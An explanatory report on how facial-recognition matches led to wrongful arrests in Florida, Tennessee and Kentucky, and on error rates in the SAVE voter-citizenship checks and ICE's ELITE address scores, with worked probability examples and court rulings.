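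In January 2024 an officer showed the restaurant's manager six photographs, first one at a time and then all together. The manager wrote that she was "100% percent sure" about Dillon's. She had worked that night but had been busy, and she knew the man in the footage as a regular customer. Nobody showed the girl any photographs. Two days later an analyst found that licence-plate cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the incident.

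After six months with no entries in the case file, the investigator asked for an arrest warrant. The judge read about the 93% match and the manager's choice but, according to the lawsuit, not about the phone call, the plate search, the manager's remark about a regular customer, or the distance to Dillon's home.

The plate search was fairly weak evidence, because the man could have walked or come in someone else's car. Leaving out that the candidate lived 300 miles away mattered far more. Suppose one in 200 of a restaurant's regular customers lives that far away, compared with a quarter of the people in a Florida database. Learning that the candidate does too would divide the odds of a match by 50, so a candidate with an even chance of being the right man would drop to about 2%.

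A deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August 2024. He spent the night in jail, then paid $1,500 and pledged his truck to get out. News4JAX (2026) reported that prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest, once further investigation had shown that police had the wrong man. The Jacksonville Beach police have said only that prosecutors make the decision on a warrant.

### Two more arrests in Jacksonville

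In April 2025 a man bought a car from a stranger in a Jacksonville supermarket car park, learned that it was stolen and went to the sheriff's office. Investigators ran a face search using surveillance footage and, according to WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice*, a fake Georgia identity card. The software returned Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, as an 85% match. The report describes this as a match "with 85 percent accuracy", an easy misreading of a percentage score.

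The buyer then picked Richardson from a photo line-up, according to AfroTech. He chose the wrong man even though, unlike the McDonald's manager, he had dealt with the culprit in person.

Richardson's time cards cleared him by showing that he was at work, 400 miles away, when the thief sold the car. A call to his employer before the arrest might have prevented it. Lancaster (2026), in *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*, reports that Richardson spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. Richardson says that he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

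A third case became public in September 2026. Payne (2026) attributes the arrest of an innocent 38-year-old father, called Nick in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, to faulty use of face recognition and a lack of investigative rigour. The case cost him $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter for a time. Webster-Bass (2026), in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops*, reports that the deputy who made the mistake is not on the list of unreliable officers.

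### Angela Lipps

Angela Lipps, of Tennessee, spent about twice as long in jail as Richardson. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating bank thefts when a face search led them to her, and officers arrested her in July 2025 at Fargo's request. McConvey (2026) reports in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* that she was in jail for six months. Her lawsuit alleges that Fargo police treated the match as probable cause without corroborating evidence. If that is right, they did less to check the match than police in Florida, who at least held a line-up.

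### Alain Vizcay Osorio and the Kentucky ruling

Osorio's lawsuit makes the same allegation as Lipps's, and it has already produced a ruling. On 30 August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller refused, the man left, and a detective ran a still from the bank's camera through face-recognition software. According to the lawsuit, as relayed by the newsletter Uniting Now in *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (2026), the search returned two people. One was Osorio, a Nebraska resident with an old booking photo, and the other was a man with a Facebook profile.

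At least one of the two matches had to be wrong. The lawsuit does not explain why the detective chose Osorio, and it alleges that Osorio and the man at the bank had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank when the man presented the cheque.

Osorio sued the detective for false arrest and malicious prosecution. On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime.

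The judge also denied the detective qualified immunity at this stage. Qualified immunity protects officials from claims for damages unless they broke clearly established law, and the detective had argued that Osorio had not shown such a violation. A warrant normally protects an officer too, because a judge has approved the arrest. But Meredith saw "good reason" to think that no judge would have issued this one if the detective had "painted a full picture" of how he arrived at Osorio.

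In ruling on whether to dismiss the case, the judge had to assume that the plaintiff's allegations were true and decide whether they would amount to a violation. No court has yet found that the detective relied on the match alone, and he denies wrongdoing. A district judge's opinion also does not bind other courts, though lawyers in similar cases can cite it.

The ruling, as ID Tech describes it, also does not establish how much corroboration is enough. Osorio alleges that there was none. The investigators in Dillon's and Richardson's cases each had a witness who was sure, and the ruling leaves open the harder question of whether that is enough.

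The judge's phrase also overstates what the software did. The search returned two men, and the detective drew the conclusion. The part of the ruling about the warrant is therefore the most likely to change police work, since it suggests that an officer who hides how weak a match was may be held personally responsible.

### Why "only a lead" fails in practice

Most of the police in these cases already had a rule against arresting people on a match alone. Florence police policy treats matches only as leads, according to Osorio's lawsuit. The Jacksonville Beach order does the same. The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy states that a search result is neither a positive identification nor probable cause, and the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) offers towns a template with a similar rule. Jacksonville's sheriff has said he would probably throw out anyone who came to him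 with a face match as probable cause.

Police in Reno, Nevada, arrested a man named Killinger after a face-search match. According to his lawsuit, which Biometric Update quotes, the officer testified in January 2026 that such an arrest required corroboration and that there had been none.

But the rule does not define corroboration. The Jacksonville Beach order calls for "the agency's own identity determination", and an officer can meet that by comparing two photographs, which even trained reviewers often get wrong when the faces look alike. A line-up seems to meet it better. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames police for treating search candidates as probable cause. That is only partly right for Dillon and Richardson, because in both cases the police did seek a second piece of evidence, although the one they chose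 depended on the first.

A line-up usually contains one suspect and several fillers, people whom police know to be innocent and have picked because they resemble the suspect. If police found the suspect through a face search, he is in the line-up because he looks like the culprit, so he resembles the culprit more than the fillers do. A witness who remembers the culprit's face fairly well will tend to pick the suspect, even if he is innocent. The ACLU says witnesses picked the falsely matched person in more than half of the 15 known cases. The ACLU (2024) called an identification that rests only on a search result inherently suggestive, in a brief in the case of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested in 2023.

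A line-up pick is weaker evidence when a face search found the suspect. For example, suppose witnesses pick the real culprit 60% of the time. If police found an innocent suspect through a car registration, he may look nothing like the culprit, and witnesses might pick him 10% of the time. If a face search found him because he resembles the culprit, they might pick him 45% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pick is 6 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. If a suspect had a 9% chance of being the culprit before the line-up, a pick raises that chance to 37% in the first case but only 12% in the second.

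The witness's confidence doesn't solve this problem, because a close resemblance can make an honest witness very sure. A warrant that lists the match and the line-up then appears to rest on two pieces of evidence. In Dillon's case, the warrant request included the fact that the manager had chosen the same man as the software.

Police could make the line-up more informative by choosing fillers who resemble the culprit as closely as the suspect does. They could find such fillers by running the same search on photographs of people who were in prison at the time of the crime. According to the ACLU, Detroit and Indiana take a simpler approach and forbid arrests based only on a match and a line-up. Action News Jax reported that Detroit added safeguards when it paid $300,000 to settle the case of Robert Williams, whom its police wrongly arrested in 2020.

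Such a ban pushes officers towards evidence unrelated to faces. In Dillon's case, some of that evidence may have been easy to get. The man in the footage collected his food without ordering at the counter, so Dillon's lawyers infer that the man ordered online, probably through an account with a phone number, email address or bank card. They believe police never asked McDonald's for the record of the order.

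Jones (2026), in *The Face of Criminality*, proposes requiring a warrant for the face search itself. That could reduce the number of searches, but a judge who approves a search in advance can't know whether it will return the right person. A second judge would still have to decide on the arrest, probably with the same incomplete information.

### The argument for leads

Police argue that a lead can be valuable even if it is usually wrong. The best-known American estimate of the error rate comes from James Craig, a former Detroit police chief. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) for Robert Williams quotes him as saying that using the technology by itself would misidentify people 96% of the time. Craig was guessing, but even at that rate one search in 25 would name the culprit. If each name took two hours to check, police would spend 50 hours for each correct one. In a robbery with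 no other evidence, that may well be worth the time, provided that police do check each name and the other 24 people never hear about it.

This is a good argument for running searches but not for making arrests, a distinction police statements rarely make. The Kentucky League of Cities says the technology increases public safety, and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, asked about Richardson, called it "just one tool in a large toolbox".

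Few figures are available to support the argument. Officers run more than 8,000 searches a month on FACES, according to the first version of Dillon's lawsuit. They presumably find the results useful, but the figure doesn't show how many crimes the searches helped solve. British police forces also complained about lost leads when they got the higher threshold reversed, but they didn't show how many of those leads were correct. London's live cameras have published outcomes, but they compare passers-by with a short watchlist, so their results are weak evidence about searches of millions of old photographs.

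The software has also improved since Craig spoke, so its leads are more useful. But a better algorithm can still match an innocent look-alike when the culprit isn't in the database, or when an officer searches with a photograph of a screen.

### What the cases cannot show

A single well-documented case is enough to show that every check after the search can fail. Such cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, however many there are, because nobody has published how many American searches led to arrests, how many of those arrests were correct, or how many innocent people officers questioned and let go.

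The number of wrongful arrests is uncertain. The ACLU's complaint reports 15, while News4JAX, citing Dillon's lawyers, reports more than two dozen since 2019. The complaint's list of earlier cases does not include Osorio's or Killinger's. A case usually becomes public because the person had a solid alibi and found a lawyer or a reporter. Someone who was home alone at the time of the crime, or who accepted a plea bargain to get out of jail, may never be counted.

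The handful of known wrongful arrests in Florida is compatible with very different error rates. At 8,000 searches a month, FACES handles about 96,000 a year. If 2% of them lead to an arrest, that makes about 1,900 arrests. An error rate of one in 1,000 would mean about two wrongful arrests a year, and one in 20 would mean 96, most of which would have gone unreported in the news.

The cases can't settle the question of bias either. One of Dillon's lawyers told Action News Jax that almost all the people in the known cases are Black. Higher false match rates for Black faces would produce this pattern, but so would police searching for Black suspects more often, and both may be true.

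A sheriff's office could estimate the missing rates by following up a random sample of its own past searches, including those that led nowhere.

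## Government record matching: voter rolls and immigration addresses

Government agencies also act on matches between records, often with no photograph for a second person to compare. Two American systems, SAVE and ELITE, give such results to officials who can cancel a vote or make an arrest. SAVE checks voter rolls for noncitizens, and ELITE scores the home addresses of people immigration agents may want to detain.

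### What SAVE connects

Congress created SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) in 1986 to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. For nearly forty years it mainly searched immigration records, one person at a time, by immigration number. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) connected it to Social Security Administration (SSA) records and let states upload whole voter rolls, as the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describes.

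A state submits each voter's name, birth date and full or partial Social Security number. SSA compares them with its own file and reports separately whether the number, the name and the birth date match. It also reports whether the file lists the person as a citizen. According to the court, the state receives a status and any error messages, not a match score.

If SSA finds the voter but doesn't list them as a citizen, the software searches 16 more federal systems, provided it has an immigration number. An analyst then reviews the cases still open, according to the Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026). The first voter checks may have been less thorough. In October 2025, DHS acknowledged that searches by Social Security number did not allow a second or third review step, according to NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen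 voters*.

### The wrong person or an old status

A false flag can come from a linkage error, when the software finds someone else's record, or from stale data, when it finds the right record but the status is out of date. Kathleen Romig, a former Social Security official, described linkage errors to ProPublica with the example of two Jane Smiths, one a citizen and one not. If the software confuses them, the citizen could lose her vote. Mix-ups are more likely because many states hold only part of each voter's Social Security number.

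At the rates in the earlier worked example, if Texas compares 18 million voters with 300 million Social Security records, about 2 million pairs of strangers will share a name and birth date, and about 200 of those pairs will also share the last four digits of their Social Security numbers. The correlation between first names and surnames could raise the 200 to 2,000. But such a match wrongly flags a voter only if the stranger's record shows a noncitizen and the software uses that record instead of the voter's own.

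Stale data therefore probably cause most of the false flags. Immigrants often get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and SSA doesn't require them to report the change. One member of the League of Women Voters, a civic group that sued over the system, tried and failed to update the record. SSA had warned that its citizenship data might be out of date when agencies used them for other purposes.

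Anthony Nel, a Texan born in South Africa, became a citizen as a teenager when his parents did. SAVE flagged him anyway. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which runs SAVE, warns in a fact sheet that the system may be unable to confirm citizenship acquired this way.

A missed match can keep an old status in place. A federal official told Missouri, in emails obtained by The Texas Tribune and ProPublica, that some of the most accurate citizenship records are in DHS's own files, but that searching them takes an immigration number, which SAVE can't always find. When it can't, the software links the person to the old record but not to the newer one. Raising the match threshold wouldn't help, because the link to the old record is correct.

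Jane Nelson, then the Texas secretary of state, told Travis County that SAVE's results counted as a "strong match" but that counties should treat them as weak matches. That was sensible advice, because even a perfect match with a Social Security record shows only whose record it is.

### What the counties found

The table gives results for some counties in Texas and Missouri, which were among the first states to use the new system. The third column counts flagged voters who turned out to be citizens or whom officials took off the list after a recheck.

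| County | Voters flagged | Found to be citizens or taken off | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boone, Missouri | 74 | 41 | 55% |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 | 81% |
| Denton, Texas | 84 | at least 12 | at least 14% |
| Moore, Texas | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Duval, Texas | 3 | 3 | 100% |

The Missouri figures come from a federal recheck. Boone County received 74 names in November 2025, and 33 remained in January, after DHS had gained access to passport data. The 41 people removed from the list included a man whom the county clerk's staff had helped register to vote at his naturalisation ceremony. The remaining 33 are unconfirmed, so the final error rate could be higher than 55%.

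The Texas figures are minimums because most counties relied on voters to send in proof. In Denton County, 12 of the 84 flagged voters proved that they were citizens (NPR counted 14). Another 14 had marked on their registration forms that they were not citizens, and staff had registered them by mistake. Nearly half of these 26 settled cases were therefore false flags. The other 58 were unsettled. If only half of the citizens on the list had answered the county's letter, the list would include 24 citizens (29%). If only a quarter had answered, it would include 48 (57%).

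Reports conflict on how many of the 97 voters SAVE flagged in Travis County had already proved their citizenship to the state's driver's licence agency. The Texas Tribune says 11 and The Washington Times (2026) says 65, and neither explains the difference. Across 97 Texas counties that had made some kind of check, more than 5% of the flagged voters turned out to be citizens.

Texas could have found many of these people before anyone wrote to them, but it sent out the lists without first checking them against its own licence records. In April 2026, Nelson wrote to USCIS asking it to make sure it was using the most accurate data and to tell Texas if it later confirmed that a flagged voter was a citizen. Her office had received no reply by July, when Votebeat reported on the letter. Nelson also called SAVE a "critically important data set" and pointed out that state licence records can be out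 of date too.

### Why an accurate check still produces wrong flags

SAVE flags very few voters. It flagged 2,724 of more than 18 million in Texas and 390 of 2.8 million in Louisiana. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports the government's total since May 2025 as 28,635 potential noncitizens among more than 65 million voters in 26 states, or about one in 2,270. Even if every flag were wrong, fewer than 0.1% of citizens would have been flagged.

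This level of accuracy isn't enough because so few registered voters are noncitizens. If 1 in 10,000 voters is a noncitizen (the same base rate as in the two-file example in the first section), a check that found every noncitizen and wrongly flagged only 1 in 10,000 citizens would still be wrong in about half of its flags.

The average also doesn't show which citizens are wrongly flagged. If half of the 28,635 flags were wrong, the average risk of being wrongly flagged would be 1 in 4,500 for a citizen on the rolls. But if one voter in ten was born abroad and all the errors fell on them, their risk would be 1 in 450.

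Searching a smaller group of more suspect voters doesn't necessarily help. Missouri checked only about 6,000 voters whom it had some reason to doubt, and the first results still contained hundreds of errors. The state's reasons for doubt probably applied to naturalised citizens as well as noncitizens.

The flags also leave out a larger group of voters whose citizenship SAVE could not determine. By August 2025, SAVE had confirmed that 96.3% of the voters it had checked were citizens and listed 0.04% as noncitizens. For another 3.1%, it either found no record or needed more information, according to ProPublica. If that share held for 65 million voters, it would be about 2 million people. The states' agreements with DHS require officials to check these voters further and, if that fails, to contact them for proof of citizenship.

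### What the 98% measures

USCIS told Congress in 2026 that SAVE's accuracy was 98% in 2025, down from 99% in 2024, and the agency cut its target from 99% to 97%. The figure is the share of manual checks in which employees reached the right answer, not the share of voters the system classifies correctly. A 2% error rate across 65 million voters would mean 1.3 million errors, about 45 times the number of flags.

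Nor is it the share of flags that are right, which also depends on how many of the people under review really are noncitizens.

The 98% figure may not cover the early voter checks, if searches by Social Security number skipped manual review. USCIS blamed the drop partly on the loss of experienced staff and partly on more complex cases, some caused by changes in immigration policy. This suggests that the figure includes many cases unrelated to voting.

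### The case for SAVE

The government's main defence is that SAVE doesn't disqualify anybody. The Department of Justice told the Supreme Court that the system sometimes fails to confirm citizenship but never definitively identifies anyone as a noncitizen. Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division in charge of SAVE, told the Tribune and ProPublica that states must decide what to do when the system can't verify a voter. He also denied that the launch was reckless or untested, although his deputy had boasted of testing and deploying the new version in two weeks.

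Supporters can point to the 14 people in Denton County who had declared themselves noncitizens and should never have been on the roll, and to the more than 330,000 names of dead people the check found across the states. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, which supports wider use of SAVE, told The Washington Times that 98% was pretty good for a government program. The old system was of little use to election offices because they rarely know a voter's immigration number.

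SAVE seems useful as a first screen. It reduces 65 million names to 28,635, or about 1,100 per state, and officials could check that many against licence files, registration forms and passports. What some states did with the flags is harder to defend. Missouri told counties to temporarily bar flagged voters from voting before anyone had confirmed the results. When reporters asked the secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, whether that was a problem, he called it a "good point".

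### The 2026 rulings

On 22 June 2026 a federal judge in Washington, Sparkle Sooknanan, struck down the new version of SAVE. She found that it broke the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act, and that the agencies had used citizenship data "that they knew to be unreliable" (quoted in League of Women Voters, *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Stay Pending Appeal*, 2026). Within days, DHS switched off bulk uploads and searches by Social Security number. In July a federal court in Florida ordered DHS to restore them for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio, which had earlier settled with the government.

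On 4 September an appeals court refused, by two votes to one, to suspend Sooknanan's order. The Supreme Court suspended it on 25 September, so the government could use the new SAVE again while the appeal continued. The majority reasoned that federal law bans systematic removals in the 90 days before an election but still allows checks on individual voters, which Sooknanan's order blocked. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, for the three dissenters, objected that the majority hadn't considered the harm to recently naturalised citizens. The Supreme Court didn't decide how accurate SAVE is.

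### ELITE's address score

ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement) is a map that the software company Palantir built for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* described its user guide in January 2026. An agent can draw a shape on the map to see people in that area whom ICE may want to detain. Selecting a person opens a file with their name, photograph, birth date, immigration number, address, the source of that address, and an "address confidence score" out of 100. The guide gives two example scores, 98.95 and 77.25.

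According to the guide, the score depends on where the address came from and how recent it is. The addresses come from sources including the federal health department, USCIS and CLEAR, which is probably a commercial database from Thomson Reuters. Both factors are sensible evidence of whether an address is current. But 404 Media reports no formula, and a score with two decimal places looks more precise than those two inputs could justify unless the score has been tested.

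The score also seems to leave out the chance that a record is linked to the wrong person. Before ELITE can show an address from a health file, software has to decide that the file belongs to the person on the map. A recent address from a good source could score 98.95 even if it belongs to a stranger with the same name. If one link in ten were wrong, the chance that the person lives at an address with that score would be about 89%, even if the score were otherwise perfectly calibrated.

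### How agents used it

The best evidence of ELITE's use is the testimony of a deportation officer, identified as JB, about a raid in Woodburn, Oregon, in October 2025. Officers waited outside an apartment complex, broke a van's window and pulled out a 45-year-old woman. They also scanned her face with a facial recognition app, which suggests they may not have known who she was. Lawyers say agents arrested more than 30 people that day.

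JB said the app shows how many people are in an area and "what's the likelihood of them actually being there", comparing it to Google Maps. Officers prefer a dense area to a single house where the likelihood is only 10 percent, JB said. JB described the score as a probability and said there was "no such thing as 100 percent". An officer had also called the area "target rich" in a text thread. JB said this meant agents had run licence plates there and found vehicles registered to people with a criminal or immigration connection, so ELITE wasn't the only basis for choosing the area.

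An agent who picks places by adding up probabilities will often choose one where most of the addresses are wrong. Suppose an apartment complex has 40 people on the map, each with a 25% chance of living there. Agents can expect to find ten of them, compared with one at a house that scores 98.95. The other 30 addresses are out of date, and somebody else probably lives at most of them. Agents can therefore meet many people they aren't looking for, even if the score is fairly reliable for each address.

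Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* argues that the score is better suited to deciding where agents should wait, such as in car parks and on pavements, than to supporting a search warrant, since it can't show that a person is inside a particular home at a given time. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, said officers on a targeted operation may ask people around the target to prove who they are.

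The guide tells agents to do their "due diligence" and confirm that a target is removable before acting. A score of 98.95 applies to the address and is not evidence about the person's immigration status.

### No published check

There appears to be no public test comparing ELITE's scores with what agents found at the addresses. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) found no public information on the tool's accuracy or its safeguards for human review. DHS describes ELITE as a tool for producing address data in a standard format, not a main basis for decisions with legal effect. That description keeps it out of the "high impact" category of government AI, for which agencies must manage risks. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that the government never published a legally required privacy assessment. An advocacy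 group has sued ICE for its records on Palantir's tools, according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir's ELITE*.

ICE could test its address scores through its own visits. If agents went to 100 addresses scored near 77 and recorded whether the person lived there, not just whether they were home, the results would show the share of correct addresses at that score to within about eight percentage points. The sample would need to include addresses that agents normally skip.

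Calibrating match scores against arrest reports would also require honest records. Mustafa Kasubhai, the federal judge hearing the case about the Woodburn raid, has restricted arrests without a warrant in Oregon. He found that an officer had lied in an arrest record and that ICE's reporting of such arrests was unreliable, according to *Judge calls for more ICE agents on witness stand* (Rahman, 2026).

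### Who has to disprove the match

A voter whom SAVE wrongly flags usually gets a letter. In Texas the voter has 30 days to send a passport, birth certificate or naturalisation certificate, and the county cancels the registration if it gets no answer. Denton County cancelled Nel's registration and 55 others for this reason, including five whose letters came back as undeliverable. A voter can get back on the roll by showing the documents later, but somebody who never saw the letter may learn of the cancellation only when trying to vote. In a survey, 7% of adult citizens in Texas had no easy access to such documents. USCIS also refers flagged voters for possible criminal investigation.

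When election officials treat a flagged voter's failure to reply as proof of noncitizenship, they remove citizens who don't answer and don't count those removals as errors. This makes SAVE look more accurate when fewer people reply.

ELITE gives people less chance to object. The person at a wrong address doesn't know a score exists and may have to prove their status to an agent on the spot. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues point out that a federal law on record matching between agencies requires notice and a chance to verify the data before any adverse action, but it is unclear whether the law covers ELITE. They found no sign that anyone had received such notice.

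An agency that doesn't bear the full harm of its errors will tend to act on weaker evidence than it should. Suppose a county loses 1 unit by sending a letter to someone wrongly flagged, and 10 by missing a noncitizen. By the threshold rule in the section on calibration, the county should write to anyone with at least a 9% chance of being a noncitizen (1/11). If the false flag also takes 50 units from the voter in time, fees and perhaps a lost vote, the threshold rises to 84% (51/61). Checking the state's own files first is an inexpensive way to get closer to that figure. With ELITE, an error that wastes one trip for the agency may take away the wrong person's freedom, so the gap between the two thresholds is probably wider.

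The two systems may soon share data. *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* (Kimery, 2026) reports that ICE plans to move voter data, combined with other records, into ELITE. Voter rolls hold home addresses from a government source, many of them recent, so these addresses could well score high. A naturalised citizen whose recorded immigration status is outdated could then appear on an agent's map with a very reliable address.
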